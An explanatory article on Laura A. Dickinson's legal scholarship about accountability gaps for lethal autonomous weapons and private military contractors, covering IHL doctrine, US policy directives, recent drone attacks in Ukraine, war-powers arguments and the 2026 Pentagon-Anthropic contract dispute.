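# Laura A. Dickinson on accountability for lethal autonomous weapons and military AI

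## Who is Laura Dickinson, and what problem does she address?

Laura A. Dickinson is a professor at George Washington University Law School who writes on national security, human rights and the law of armed conflict. Her subjects include autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Dickinson (2018) argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that when such a weapon causes unlawful harm, criminal prosecutions and civil suits will often fail to hold anyone responsible. She thinks lawyers have overlooked another option, which she calls administrative accountability: investigations, non-criminal sanctions and organisational reforms within government.

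### Career

Dickinson graduated from Yale Law School in 1996 and clerked at the US Supreme Court in 1997–98 for Justice Harry Blackmun, while also doing a clerk's full work for Justice Stephen Breyer. From 1999 to 2000 she advised Harold Hongju Koh, who then ran the State Department's human rights bureau. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists accountability in East Timor among her tasks there, along with the establishment of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, a tribunal for crimes during that country's civil war. Several of her early articles concern courts of this kind, including "The Promise of Hybrid Courts" (2003). She wrote about trials for years before turning to sanctions short of prosecution.

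By 2005 she was also writing about private military contractors. That work led to *Outsourcing War and Peace* (2011), a book on how to preserve the values that public law protects when government acts, once private companies take over the work.

In 2016 and 2017 she served as Special Counsel to the General Counsel of the Defense Department, its chief lawyer, and advised on the use of force abroad, detention and the International Criminal Court. This experience is relevant to her work because the department would have to apply many of her preferred remedies to itself. She has taught at George Washington University since 2011 and has held its Lyle T. Alverson chair since 2024. She has held two fellowships at the Lieber Institute for Law and Land Warfare, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, most recently as a senior fellow in 2023–24.

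### The law and the accountability gap

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a war may fight. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons concerns its rules for attacks. The principle of distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and limit civilian harm.

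Critics question whether a machine could ever apply these rules. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Markus Wagner, who doubts that even a very sophisticated system could tell an armed terrorist from a child with a toy gun. Proponents reply that machines do not panic or take revenge, and might therefore spare civilians whom frightened soldiers would kill. Dickinson takes no side. She argues that accountability is a problem whoever is right, because even a weapon designed to follow the law and capable of doing so may malfunction and kill the wrong people.

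The problem arises because a violation of IHL is not always a war crime. A war crime is a serious violation for which an individual can be punished, and for most war crimes a prosecutor must show that the accused acted "willfully", which covers intent and recklessness. An artillery officer who neglects to check a map and shells an apartment block may well have broken the rule on precautions. But if the officer neither meant to hit civilians nor knowingly ran the risk, the officer probably did not commit a war crime.

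Scholars use the term "accountability gap" for cases where an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and existing law holds no person or body to account. The gap can arise because the weapon, unlike a soldier who chooses a target, has no state of mind for a court to examine, and the commander, the operator and the programmer may each have expected it to behave lawfully. Dickinson frames the problem with a question from administrative law, "who is accountable to whom?" The weapon is a cause of the harm but does not clearly qualify as a "who", and the people around it may not qualify either. She adds that some failures fall outside international humanitarian law, so even a perfect system for punishing war crimes would miss them.

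### What counts as autonomous

The size of the gap depends on which weapons count as autonomous, and Dickinson compares several definitions. Under the Defense Department's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it selects the target itself after activation. If a human operator has selected the target or a specific group of targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if nobody steers it afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a "fire and forget" missile therefore counts as semi-autonomous.

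The International Committee of the Red Cross, in the 2011 report that Dickinson quotes, drew no clear line between categories. It described an autonomous weapon as one that functions independently after a human has deployed it, and that can detect or verify a type of target and then fire. Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by the position of the human instead:

- with a human *in* the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command;
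- with a human *on* the loop, it can attack by itself but an operator can override it;
- with a human *out of* the loop, it selects targets and attacks "without any human input or interaction".

The last of these, read literally, is narrower than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because somebody always has to switch the weapon on or tell it what to look for.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars on whom Dickinson draws, find that differently worded definitions of autonomous weapons share a common idea, which is whether a human operator can realistically override the machine as it selects and attacks targets. They also require that the weapon select among targets, which excludes landmines because they operate without a human but don't choose what to attack.

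In practice, they argue, autonomy is a continuum. A machine might recognise the signature of an enemy weapon and alert an operator, who decides whether to fire. It might start the attack itself and leave the operator only a veto. A more capable machine might select a target and wait for permission, or estimate the civilian damage and hold fire if it exceeds a set level. At some point the human role becomes "vanishingly small" and the weapon is autonomous in function, whatever it is called. Existing defensive systems can come close to that point, by Dickinson's account. When a mortar round is seconds away, the operator often gets only a brief chance to accept or reject the system's choice. She therefore treats semi-autonomous weapons as part of the same problem.

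There is still no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026) starts from that problem in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This proposal would extend the inquiry well beyond a single drone or missile, the focus of most definitions in Dickinson's chapter.

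### The technology since 2018

Dickinson wrote that no fully autonomous weapons were in operation and that they might be decades away, "depending on how autonomy is defined". She needed that qualification because more than 30 countries already had systems that shot down incoming rockets and shells with minimal human involvement, mostly from fixed positions in simple surroundings. Her opening examples include Israel's Harpy, which she describes as autonomously seeking out enemy radar and diving into it. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that finds its own radar target already seems autonomous. Her forecast makes most sense as a claim about weapons that choose among many kinds of targets, including people, in complex surroundings.

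That forecast has not held up. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes two lethal attacks in Ukraine. In about 2024, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers, probably the first people to die in an attack by fully autonomous drones. The drones used AI to identify targets within an area that humans had selected. The account reached the press only in June 2026. Its details deserve some caution because it comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with an interest in such a story.

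The evidence for the other attack is better. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia: a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. According to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by Yildirim (2026) in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, the drone was heading for propane tanks at a gas station when it hit a wall and exploded. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell the minicomputer in Russia, but buyers can find it on resale markets.

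Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia as an example of the accountability gap. "Who intended those deaths?" he asks, given that the operators had chosen a category of target and no particular victim. The question is fair, but the case is less clear than he suggests. A gas station is normally a civilian object. If the people who programmed the drone knew that this one served no military purpose, a prosecutor could charge them with attacking it, and the drone's autonomy would be no defence. It is also arguable whether the drone was autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It was if it was searching for anything that looked like a tank, but if its programmers had selected those particular tanks, it resembles a guided missile that missed.

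Bakhmut is a poor test for a different reason. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so their deaths do not by themselves show a violation. Kokhanovskyy's remark that "everything will be dead" in the chosen area is more worrying, because it suggests that a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is unlikely to be spared. Both attacks show that Dickinson's subject is no longer a distant prospect, though neither quite matches the situation that most concerns her, in which people deploy a weapon lawfully and in good faith and it then does something unlawful.

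### Was there ever a US ban?

The Defense Department had no ban on fully autonomous weapons, although Dickinson wrote that it had adopted "a temporary ban on lethal, fully autonomous systems" while ensuring "meaningful human control" over semi-autonomous ones. Her source for the ban is *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Ashton Carter signed as Deputy Secretary of Defense. Some officers shared this common misreading. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that policy required a human in the decision to fire, and says he was "simply wrong".

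In January 2023, the Pentagon replaced the 2012 text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new text is longer, with a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise them, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The directive sets out a permission procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, covered weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three at both stages. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. The procedure binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations.

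The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", not "meaningful human control". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a human can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Dickinson's legal argument does not depend on the mistake. If anything, the correction makes her argument more pressing, because readers who believe in the ban will assume the hardest cases are hypothetical for American forces, when the policy has allowed for them since 2012.

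On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The deadline passed in early September. As of early December, no update had been confirmed, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

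Meanwhile the department is building an organisation to use such weapons at scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a four-star headquarters that would combine the military's scattered drone programmes and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

### Her writing on military AI

Military AI is a small part of Dickinson's published work. She makes her argument about autonomous weapons mainly in two book chapters. One is the chapter on administrative accountability, which Oxford University Press published in 2019. The other, "Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors" (2018), connects the technology to her older subject. She also co-edited *Big Data and Armed Conflict: Legal Issues Above and Below the Armed Conflict Threshold* (2024) and contributed a chapter on legal and policy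 challenges. That book deals more with data than with weapons, and it also covers operations short of war.

The recent media appearances listed on Dickinson's George Washington University Law School page concern the deployment of troops in Los Angeles and President Trump's control of the California National Guard, rather than autonomous weapons or military AI.

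## What happens to public control when companies help run drones and automated weapons?

Dickinson thinks public control weakens when companies take over military work, and that government can recover some of that control through its contracts. She developed this view by studying interrogators and security guards in Iraq, and later extended it to companies involved with drones and automated weapons.

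### Public law values

Constitutional rights in the United States mostly restrain government, so a private company doing a government job often falls outside them. Dickinson (2006) argued in *Public Law Values in a Privatized World* that international law has a similar weakness. The Convention Against Torture, for example, covers acts in which a public official takes part or acquiesces. If a state hires a company to question prisoners, the treaty may not clearly bind the company's employees.

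The 2006 essay names three groups of "public law values" at risk: human rights norms, norms against corruption and waste, and "democratic process values". International humanitarian law is more prominent in her 2011 book, *Outsourcing War and Peace*. In her online summary of the book, *Book Discussion “Outsourcing War and Peace”*, Dickinson (2012) listed human dignity, limits on force even during war, transparency, public participation in decisions, and accountability. Some scholars doubt that public and private values can be separated. Dickinson largely agrees, and sees the blurred line as a reason to put public rules into private contracts.

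One of Dickinson's examples is Executive Outcomes, a South African company that fought for the government of Sierra Leone in the 1990s. Its officers reportedly told employees flying air strikes to "kill everybody", although the employees had warned that they could not tell civilians from rebels. Dickinson thought the order would almost certainly be a war crime if a military commander gave it, but was less sure about a contractor. The legal difference is probably smaller than she suggests, since she cites in her footnotes a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that civilians can also commit war crimes.

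Enforcement was the bigger problem. Twelve soldiers faced prosecution for abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but when Dickinson wrote in 2012, no contractor had been punished. Enforcement has improved a little since then. In 2014 a jury convicted four Blackwater security guards over the 2007 shootings in Baghdad's Nisour Square, which killed 17 civilians, but President Trump pardoned them in 2020. In 2024 another jury ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators at Abu Ghraib, to pay $42 million to three former detainees.

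Outsourcing also makes it harder for the public to find out what is being done in its name. In *Reining Privatized Power*, an interview with The Politic, Dickinson explained that each delegation adds a layer of bureaucracy, and that companies need not follow the disclosure laws that bind agencies. The Defense Department could not say how many contractors were working in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Writing public rules into contracts

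Some critics wanted to stop military outsourcing altogether. Dickinson thought this unrealistic, though she saw a strong case for abolishing armed security contractors and contract interrogators if the government could ever manage without them. Others wanted to extend treaties to companies and have courts enforce those treaties. She supported this but expected courts to reach only a few offenders.

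Dickinson drew her main alternative from domestic administrative law. The legal scholar Jody Freeman had studied how American states write public standards into contracts with private prisons and health care providers. Dickinson proposed doing the same abroad, with nine kinds of contract provision, including training, monitoring, performance benchmarks, accreditation and government takeover of failing contracts.

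The simplest contract provision would require contractors to obey the rules that bind government personnel doing the same work. None of the 60 Iraq contracts then public had a specific term requiring contractors to respect human rights, anti-corruption or transparency norms. CACI's interrogators worked under task orders issued through an agreement with the Department of the Interior. The orders called for "interrogation support" and analysis but did not expressly require compliance with the Geneva Conventions or the Convention Against Torture. A 2005 Defense Department instruction did direct contractors in general terms to follow applicable law.

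Suppose CACI had accepted such a term, one of its interrogators had then beaten a detainee, and a government monitor or whistleblower had reported it. Officials could treat the beating as a breach, end the contract and bar the firm from future work. They wouldn't have to prove that the company was acting as an arm of the state, because it had promised in writing to follow the state's rules. If the contract also gave detainees the right to enforce it, as Dickinson recommends, the victim could sue in an ordinary domestic court.

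All of this except the victim's lawsuit depends on officials who are willing to act. When the legal scholar Jeffrey Walker pointed out that agencies rarely terminate contracts for default, Dickinson (2012) agreed that they must use termination and debarment more often. Benjamin Davis, commenting on another of her 2012 posts, objected that a company can decide a breach is worth the damages it would owe, since American contract law does not award punitive damages. He doubted that contracts would deter serious abuse unless senior people also faced prosecution. This is a fair criticism of contract terms alone, but Dickinson never offered them as a substitute for criminal law. Her book also calls for more litigation, more transparency, and changes to how companies are organised.

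Dickinson has a weaker answer to the worry that governments outsource in order to avoid scrutiny. In the 2006 essay she replied that governments are not monolithic, and that many contract monitors want to do their jobs properly. But there have to be enough monitors. In 2012, more than ten years into the war in Afghanistan, she noted that a government inspector had just testified that 90% of the roughly 24,000 private security contractors there had not been properly vetted.

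Accreditation would open companies to outside inspection. Dickinson supported the International Code of Conduct for private security companies, which human rights groups, governments and the industry had written together. It had more than 200 members by 2012 and was to require certification and independent audits. She wanted the US government to hire only members, which it had not yet agreed to do.

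She also wanted contractors to get the kind of legal advice that already worked inside the armed forces. Uniformed lawyers told her that they advised commanders on whether a particular attack would be a "good shoot or a bad shoot", while contractors got no comparable advice in the field. In *Outsourcing War and Peace* (2011), an interview with Harper's, she suggested that military lawyers train and advise contractors who may use force, and that companies appoint their own people to a similar role.

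### What contractors do

At the peak of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US government employed more than 260,000 contractors there, who at times outnumbered the troops. Most had nothing to do with advanced weapons. But in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018), Dickinson argued that the growth of contracting and the growth of unmanned weapons reinforce each other, because the weapons need so many people to keep them running.

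A drone needs a large staff on the ground. Dickinson writes that a 24-hour patrol by an armed Predator or Reaper could require up to 350 people, though elsewhere in the chapter she gives 350 as the minimum. The larger Global Hawk, which only does surveillance, needs 300 to 500. Contractors repair the aircraft and, according to press reports, have also fuelled them and loaded their bombs. Some contractors steer armed drones during take-off and landing, but the Air Force says that they do not pilot them during the targeting part of a mission.

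Contractors also watch drone video. They often stay in the job longer than military analysts and become better at spotting patterns on the ground. Officially they don't choose targets, but a contractor who tells a crew that a person on screen is carrying a rifle has largely made that choice. Dickinson argues that such analysis "can often shade into decision-making". She cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that a contractor reviewing live footage had in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target.

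Contractors do more of the engineering with automated weapons. Northrop Grumman installed and maintained the Army's C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, at bases in war zones. Lockheed Martin had been the engineering agent for the Navy's Aegis combat system for forty years. The chapter describes no case where a contractor's work on an automated weapon caused an unlawful attack, so its evidence about control over targeting comes mainly from remotely piloted drones.

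US policy reserves "inherently governmental" functions, including combat, for government personnel. The rule works best when one identifiable person decides to fire, and is less useful when one company tunes the sensor, another supplies the analyst and an officer approves the result within seconds. Dividing the decision this way also makes it harder to hold any individual criminally liable.

### How low casualties became a legal argument

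Dickinson's most original claim in the 2018 chapter is about Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare and fund war, and makes the president commander-in-chief. The War Powers Resolution, passed in 1973 after Vietnam, requires the president to stop "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress has approved them. A president acting without Congress may therefore have to show that an operation is too small to be a "war" under the Constitution and does not amount to "hostilities" under the statute.

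Dickinson argues that drones and contractors keep the official casualty count down. Shooting down a drone kills no crew, and the military doesn't count contractors among its dead. This makes an operation politically easier. It also gives government lawyers a new argument that an operation putting few American troops at risk is not the kind of fighting that needs approval from Congress.

Dickinson's clearest case is Libya in 2011. President Obama joined an air campaign, authorised by the UN Security Council, to stop Muammar Qadhafi's forces from killing civilians. He did not ask Congress first, and he promised to send no ground troops except possibly for search and rescue. The United States lost one aircraft to a mechanical fault and rescued its crew. Over about seven months, American drones carried out 145 strikes, almost half of the US total.

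The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued that the Constitution did not require congressional approval. It reasoned that a conflict counts as a war only when it involves "prolonged and substantial military engagements", which typically expose American personnel to significant risk. The office concluded that the military operation in Libya was too limited to qualify.

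The 60-day limit became a problem in May. Other administration lawyers then argued, over the office's objections, that the United States was not engaged in "hostilities". The most prominent was Harold Koh, Dickinson's former boss at the State Department and by then its chief lawyer. Crewed aircraft had moved into a supporting role. Drones kept attacking until the day Qadhafi died, but they put no American lives at risk.

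Congress left the matter unsettled. On 3 June the House voted 265 to 148 against a resolution ordering American forces out of Libya within 15 days, and instead told Obama to explain his actions. Three weeks later it voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but the drone flights continued.

### Does the argument hold up?

Presidents acted alone before drones existed. Truman fought in Korea without a declaration of war, and his officials called it a "police action" although more than 30,000 Americans died in it. Dickinson acknowledges this history but argues that the new weapons and the use of contractors have "arguably catapulted the phenomenon to another level".

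The dates of the Libya intervention support only part of that claim. The Office of Legal Counsel signed its opinion on 1 April 2011, and the Pentagon announced only on 21 April that it was sending armed Predators. The constitutional argument therefore rested on the low risk of an air war without ground troops, and would have held if the US had used only crewed jets. The later argument about "hostilities" depended heavily on drones, because they allowed the attacks to continue after most American pilots had stopped flying strikes. Contractors mattered less because, by Dickinson's account, their main role in Libya came after the air campaign, too late to shape the legal reasoning.

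Her earlier example, Kosovo, is even weaker. In 1999 President Clinton joined a 78-day NATO air campaign against Yugoslavia in which no American died in combat. American drones only gathered intelligence. Contractors built refugee camps and transported fuel, and later outnumbered US troops in the Balkans by about three to two. But at the time, government lawyers defended the campaign mainly by arguing that Congress had approved it by funding it. Twelve years later, the Libya opinion used Kosovo as a precedent for low-risk operations.

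The Obama administration did not use its Libya argument in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), which began in 2014. It relied instead on the authorisations Congress passed in 2001 against al-Qaeda and in 2002 against Iraq, even though ISIS and al-Qaeda were fighting each other in Syria. Dickinson says that drones were even more significant in this campaign than in Libya, but by her own figures they carried out only about 15% of the strikes. Her concern was how a later president might use the Libya precedent, and she conceded that Obama's lawyers would probably not have stretched it to cover a campaign like the one against ISIS.

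The Trump administration later stretched the Obama administration's legal argument about Libya. In September 2025 US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. As the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit approached, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told members of Congress that the strikes were not "hostilities". According to the *Washington Post*, an official explained that drones launched from ships carried out most of the attacks, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. This is very close to the reasoning that Dickinson had warned about, but without the UN mandate and allies that Obama's lawyers could cite in Libya. The administration had also told Congress that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, so it was claiming a wartime power to kill while denying that the killing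 triggered the War Powers Resolution.

The boat strikes are better evidence for her argument about drones than anything in the chapter. They offer little support for her claim about contractors, because contractors played no visible part in the government's reasoning.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to use contract terms to restrain the government. It had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion on the dispute, the company's terms prohibited using its AI model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and on 26 February it refused.

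Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. The argument was therefore about who could rule out such a use in the future.

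Dickinson's work on contract terms predates the dispute by many years, and comparing the two is an outside inference, not a position of hers. (Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at the same law school, is its expert on "regulation by contract".) Dickinson wanted contracts to extend to companies the rules that already bound the government, whereas Anthropic wanted to bind the government to a rule that did not exist in public law. The Pentagon's own directive allows autonomous weapons after senior officials have reviewed them. Dickinson's values offer support to both sides. She values public participation, which favours leaving the decision to elected officials because they answer to voters and a software supplier does not. But she also wants to protect limits on force and accountability for its use, and Congress had passed no law on how reliable a military AI model must be.

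On 27 February President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The department relied on two separate legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk.

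Dickinson had complained that agencies rarely cut off contractors whose employees abuse people, but in this case the department moved to exclude a company within days of a disagreement over terms of use. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words showed what kinds of threat it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December,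 no decision on the petition was known.

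## Why might no one be liable when an autonomous weapon breaks the law?

Dickinson asks who would be responsible if a Harpy, Israel's radar-hunting drone, killed so many civilians that the attack violated the principle of proportionality. Her candidates are the person whose job was to override the weapon, the commander of the area, the officials who set policy for its use, the people who drafted its targeting criteria, the engineers who designed it to apply those criteria, and anyone who supplied intelligence. She poses these only as questions, but the legal rules in her two chapters suggest why each person would be hard to convict.

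An operator who could override the Harpy but let it continue after seeing a crowd beside the radar could well face a war crimes charge. But operators of such systems often have only seconds to react, and one who misread the screen was probably careless at worst. A commander who knowingly sent the weapon towards a radar in a crowded market could also be guilty of a crime, even though the Harpy found the radar by itself. But a commander who had checked the area and expected it to be empty would not have intended the deaths or knowingly risked them.

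The other candidates are further from the attack. The policy officials approved a type of weapon, perhaps years earlier, and knew nothing about this launch. The people who drafted the criteria may have specified a certain model of military radar, which is normally a lawful target. An engineer who made the weapon follow that instruction did the job correctly, and would risk liability mainly by ignoring or hiding a serious fault. An analyst who reported that no civilians were nearby may have made an honest mistake. Dickinson also thinks it unclear whether gathering the intelligence behind a strike counts as a targeting decision in criminal law.

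Dickinson accepts that some of these people might plausibly face trial, and she argues that convicting them would be difficult but not impossible. The American and British governments have suggested a simpler rule, under which the last human to make a decision about the weapon's operation is responsible. She finds this inadequate because no single person really makes the decision to strike.

The last-human rule could also be unfair. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), cites aviation research that found people kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Under the rule, the blame for the Harpy's attack could fall on an operator who had a few seconds to act and had chosen neither the weapon nor its targets.

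### Intent and command responsibility

On the intent requirement, Dickinson relies on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who separates easy cases from hard ones. The case is easy if an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians or a commander orders its use for that purpose. In the hard case, nobody acts intentionally or recklessly, but the weapon's actions still amount to a serious violation of international law. Crootof concludes that in such a case "no one can be held directly liable".

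The obstacle may be even greater at the International Criminal Court. Dickinson treats recklessness as enough for most war crimes, but *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) points out that the court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Under that standard, an officer who launched the weapon knowing it might hit civilians could still escape conviction.

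Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for a crime committed by subordinates under the superior's effective control if the superior knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it, even if the superior did not want it to happen. But Dickinson, following Crootof and the political theorist Heather Roff, explains that the doctrine assumes at least one person had the necessary intent. A court can convict a general who ignored warnings of a massacre by soldiers, because the soldiers committed murder. But if an autonomous weapon kills the same villagers by mistake, none of the general's subordinates has committed murder, so the general is not liable under the doctrine.

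Other doctrines have the same problem. Aiding and abetting requires that someone else commit a crime, and joint criminal enterprise applies only to people who take part in a shared criminal plan.

Some commentators want courts or governments to lower the standard to negligence. Dickinson cites two legal scholars who disagree, Allison Danner and Jenny Martinez. They warned that loose versions of these doctrines can become "guilt by association" and argued that command responsibility should require more than ordinary negligence. Dickinson says their argument makes perfect sense within traditional criminal law, but she also recognises that it leaves many harmful acts inside large organisations unpunished.

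### Decisions split among many people

Dickinson sees a problem beyond the absence of a guilty human. She argues that even partial autonomy "fragments the decision-making process", because the people who write software, set criteria and collect intelligence each make part of the decision before anyone launches the weapon.

Suppose the Harpy's engineers set its sensors to react to faint signals, expecting a human to check the result. The analyst doesn't mention that a market opens near the radar on Fridays, expecting the commander to ask. The commander launches on a Friday because the weapon passed its tests, and the operator trusts the commander. Together they made a terrible decision, but each relied on someone else in a way that seemed reasonable at the time. A prosecutor who must prove one person's recklessness may find only small lapses.

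Outsourcing makes it harder to establish liability, mainly for the officials above the contractors, since courts can try contractors themselves for war crimes. Command responsibility can rest on actual control over a subordinate, even without formal rank. But contractors often work outside the military chain of command, and Dickinson thinks general supervision of a large contract would probably not amount to control. She concludes that autonomy and outsourcing together create a bigger problem than the sum of their separate effects.

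Dickinson looks for a precedent in the Nuremberg trial of the major Nazi war criminals. Prosecutors there charged individuals and six organisations, including the SS, the Gestapo and the Reich Cabinet. The tribunal's charter allowed later courts to convict people simply for belonging to an organisation the tribunal had declared criminal. Prosecutors would then not have had to prove what each of a vast number of members had done.

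The judges accepted the idea only in a narrow form. They declared three of the six organisations criminal and required proof that the members shared a common purpose connected with the crimes. They also excluded members who had not known of that purpose and those the state had conscripted, unless they had personally taken part in the crimes. Dickinson argues that even at Nuremberg, judges would not drop the requirement of individual guilt to hold an organisation responsible.

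Dickinson takes her account of why organisations are so hard to judge from the legal philosopher David Luban. He quotes Robert Conot's description of Nazi officials, each of whom "considered himself nothing but a cog in the machine". He also cites Hannah Arendt, who called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because nobody in it can be held responsible. Luban thought there were harder cases than the Nazi state, because its officials either knew enough to understand that they were taking part in murder or had chosen not to find out. Dickinson thinks that combining automation with contracting may produce the harder case, in which the people involved are truly ignorant.

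Dickinson overstates this when she says that contractors may be "entirely ignorant of the larger purpose for which the drones are employed". A technician who loads bombs onto a drone knows what they are for but doesn't know that a particular strike will be unlawful, and that ignorance is enough for her argument. The comparison with the Nazi organisations also has limits. An air force unit that launches a Harpy at a radar has no criminal purpose, so even the theory that the Nuremberg judges rejected would not have covered it.

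### Can criminal law adapt?

Jens David Ohlin, a scholar of criminal law, draws a more hopeful lesson from the Nuremberg period. He argues that the doctrines from the trials dealt with commanders who used a bureaucracy as their instrument, and that a commander's responsibility depends on the commander's control, not the subordinate's state of mind. He compares an autonomous weapon to such a bureaucracy. It may make its own choices, but so do officials with discretion, and the law already holds commanders responsible for what those officials do.

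Dickinson replies that control over a bureaucracy is hard to compare with control over a complex weapon. She thinks the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 showed that people may lack meaningful control even when a human has to approve each shot. She adds that Ohlin's own account requires the commander to have been at least reckless, and that the law on recklessness is unclear.

The best answer to Dickinson's first objection is that a commander still controls the decision to launch. An officer who sends a weapon over a city knowing that nobody can predict or stop it takes an obvious risk, and the lack of later control is part of what makes the decision reckless. This answer works well for weapons with a known record of failure, but not for the case Dickinson has in mind, where the commander had good reason to trust the weapon.

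Scharf and Bazzy go further than Ohlin and want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander must train human subordinates, prevent their crimes and punish offenders. For an AI system, training would mean proper design, testing and correction of errors, while any punishment would fall on the people behind the system. Because command responsibility covers what a superior should have known, negligence could be enough to convict. They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as a kind of commander.

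Their other proposal relies on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted him as an accessory to crimes that a group committed during an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group, including by supplying weapons. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly rely on a dangerous AI system could likewise be accessories to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

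Dickinson's chapters predate this article, but her objection to command responsibility applies to it. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and calling a program a subordinate does not give it the guilty mind needed to commit one. Katanga helped a group of people who intended to attack civilians, whereas a faulty program has no intent. Scharf and Bazzy say judges could make these changes without a new treaty, but the court's statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

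The article is more convincing about evidence of risk. It mainly concerns software that recommends targets to humans, such as Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. According to press reports, officers knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong and often spent only 20 seconds on each target. A commander who sets up such a procedure can hardly claim its mistakes were unforeseeable. As armies learn more about how their systems fail, fewer attacks will fit Crootof's hard case, in which nobody was even reckless.

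Bo also rejects the idea that accountability gaps are inevitable. She was answering Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons. Heller points out that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime either. In his view, the gap matters only if it is larger with autonomous weapons than with human soldiers. His argument seriously challenges the claim that autonomy creates the problem. It weakens Dickinson's broader position less, since she never thought criminal law dealt adequately with human mistakes.

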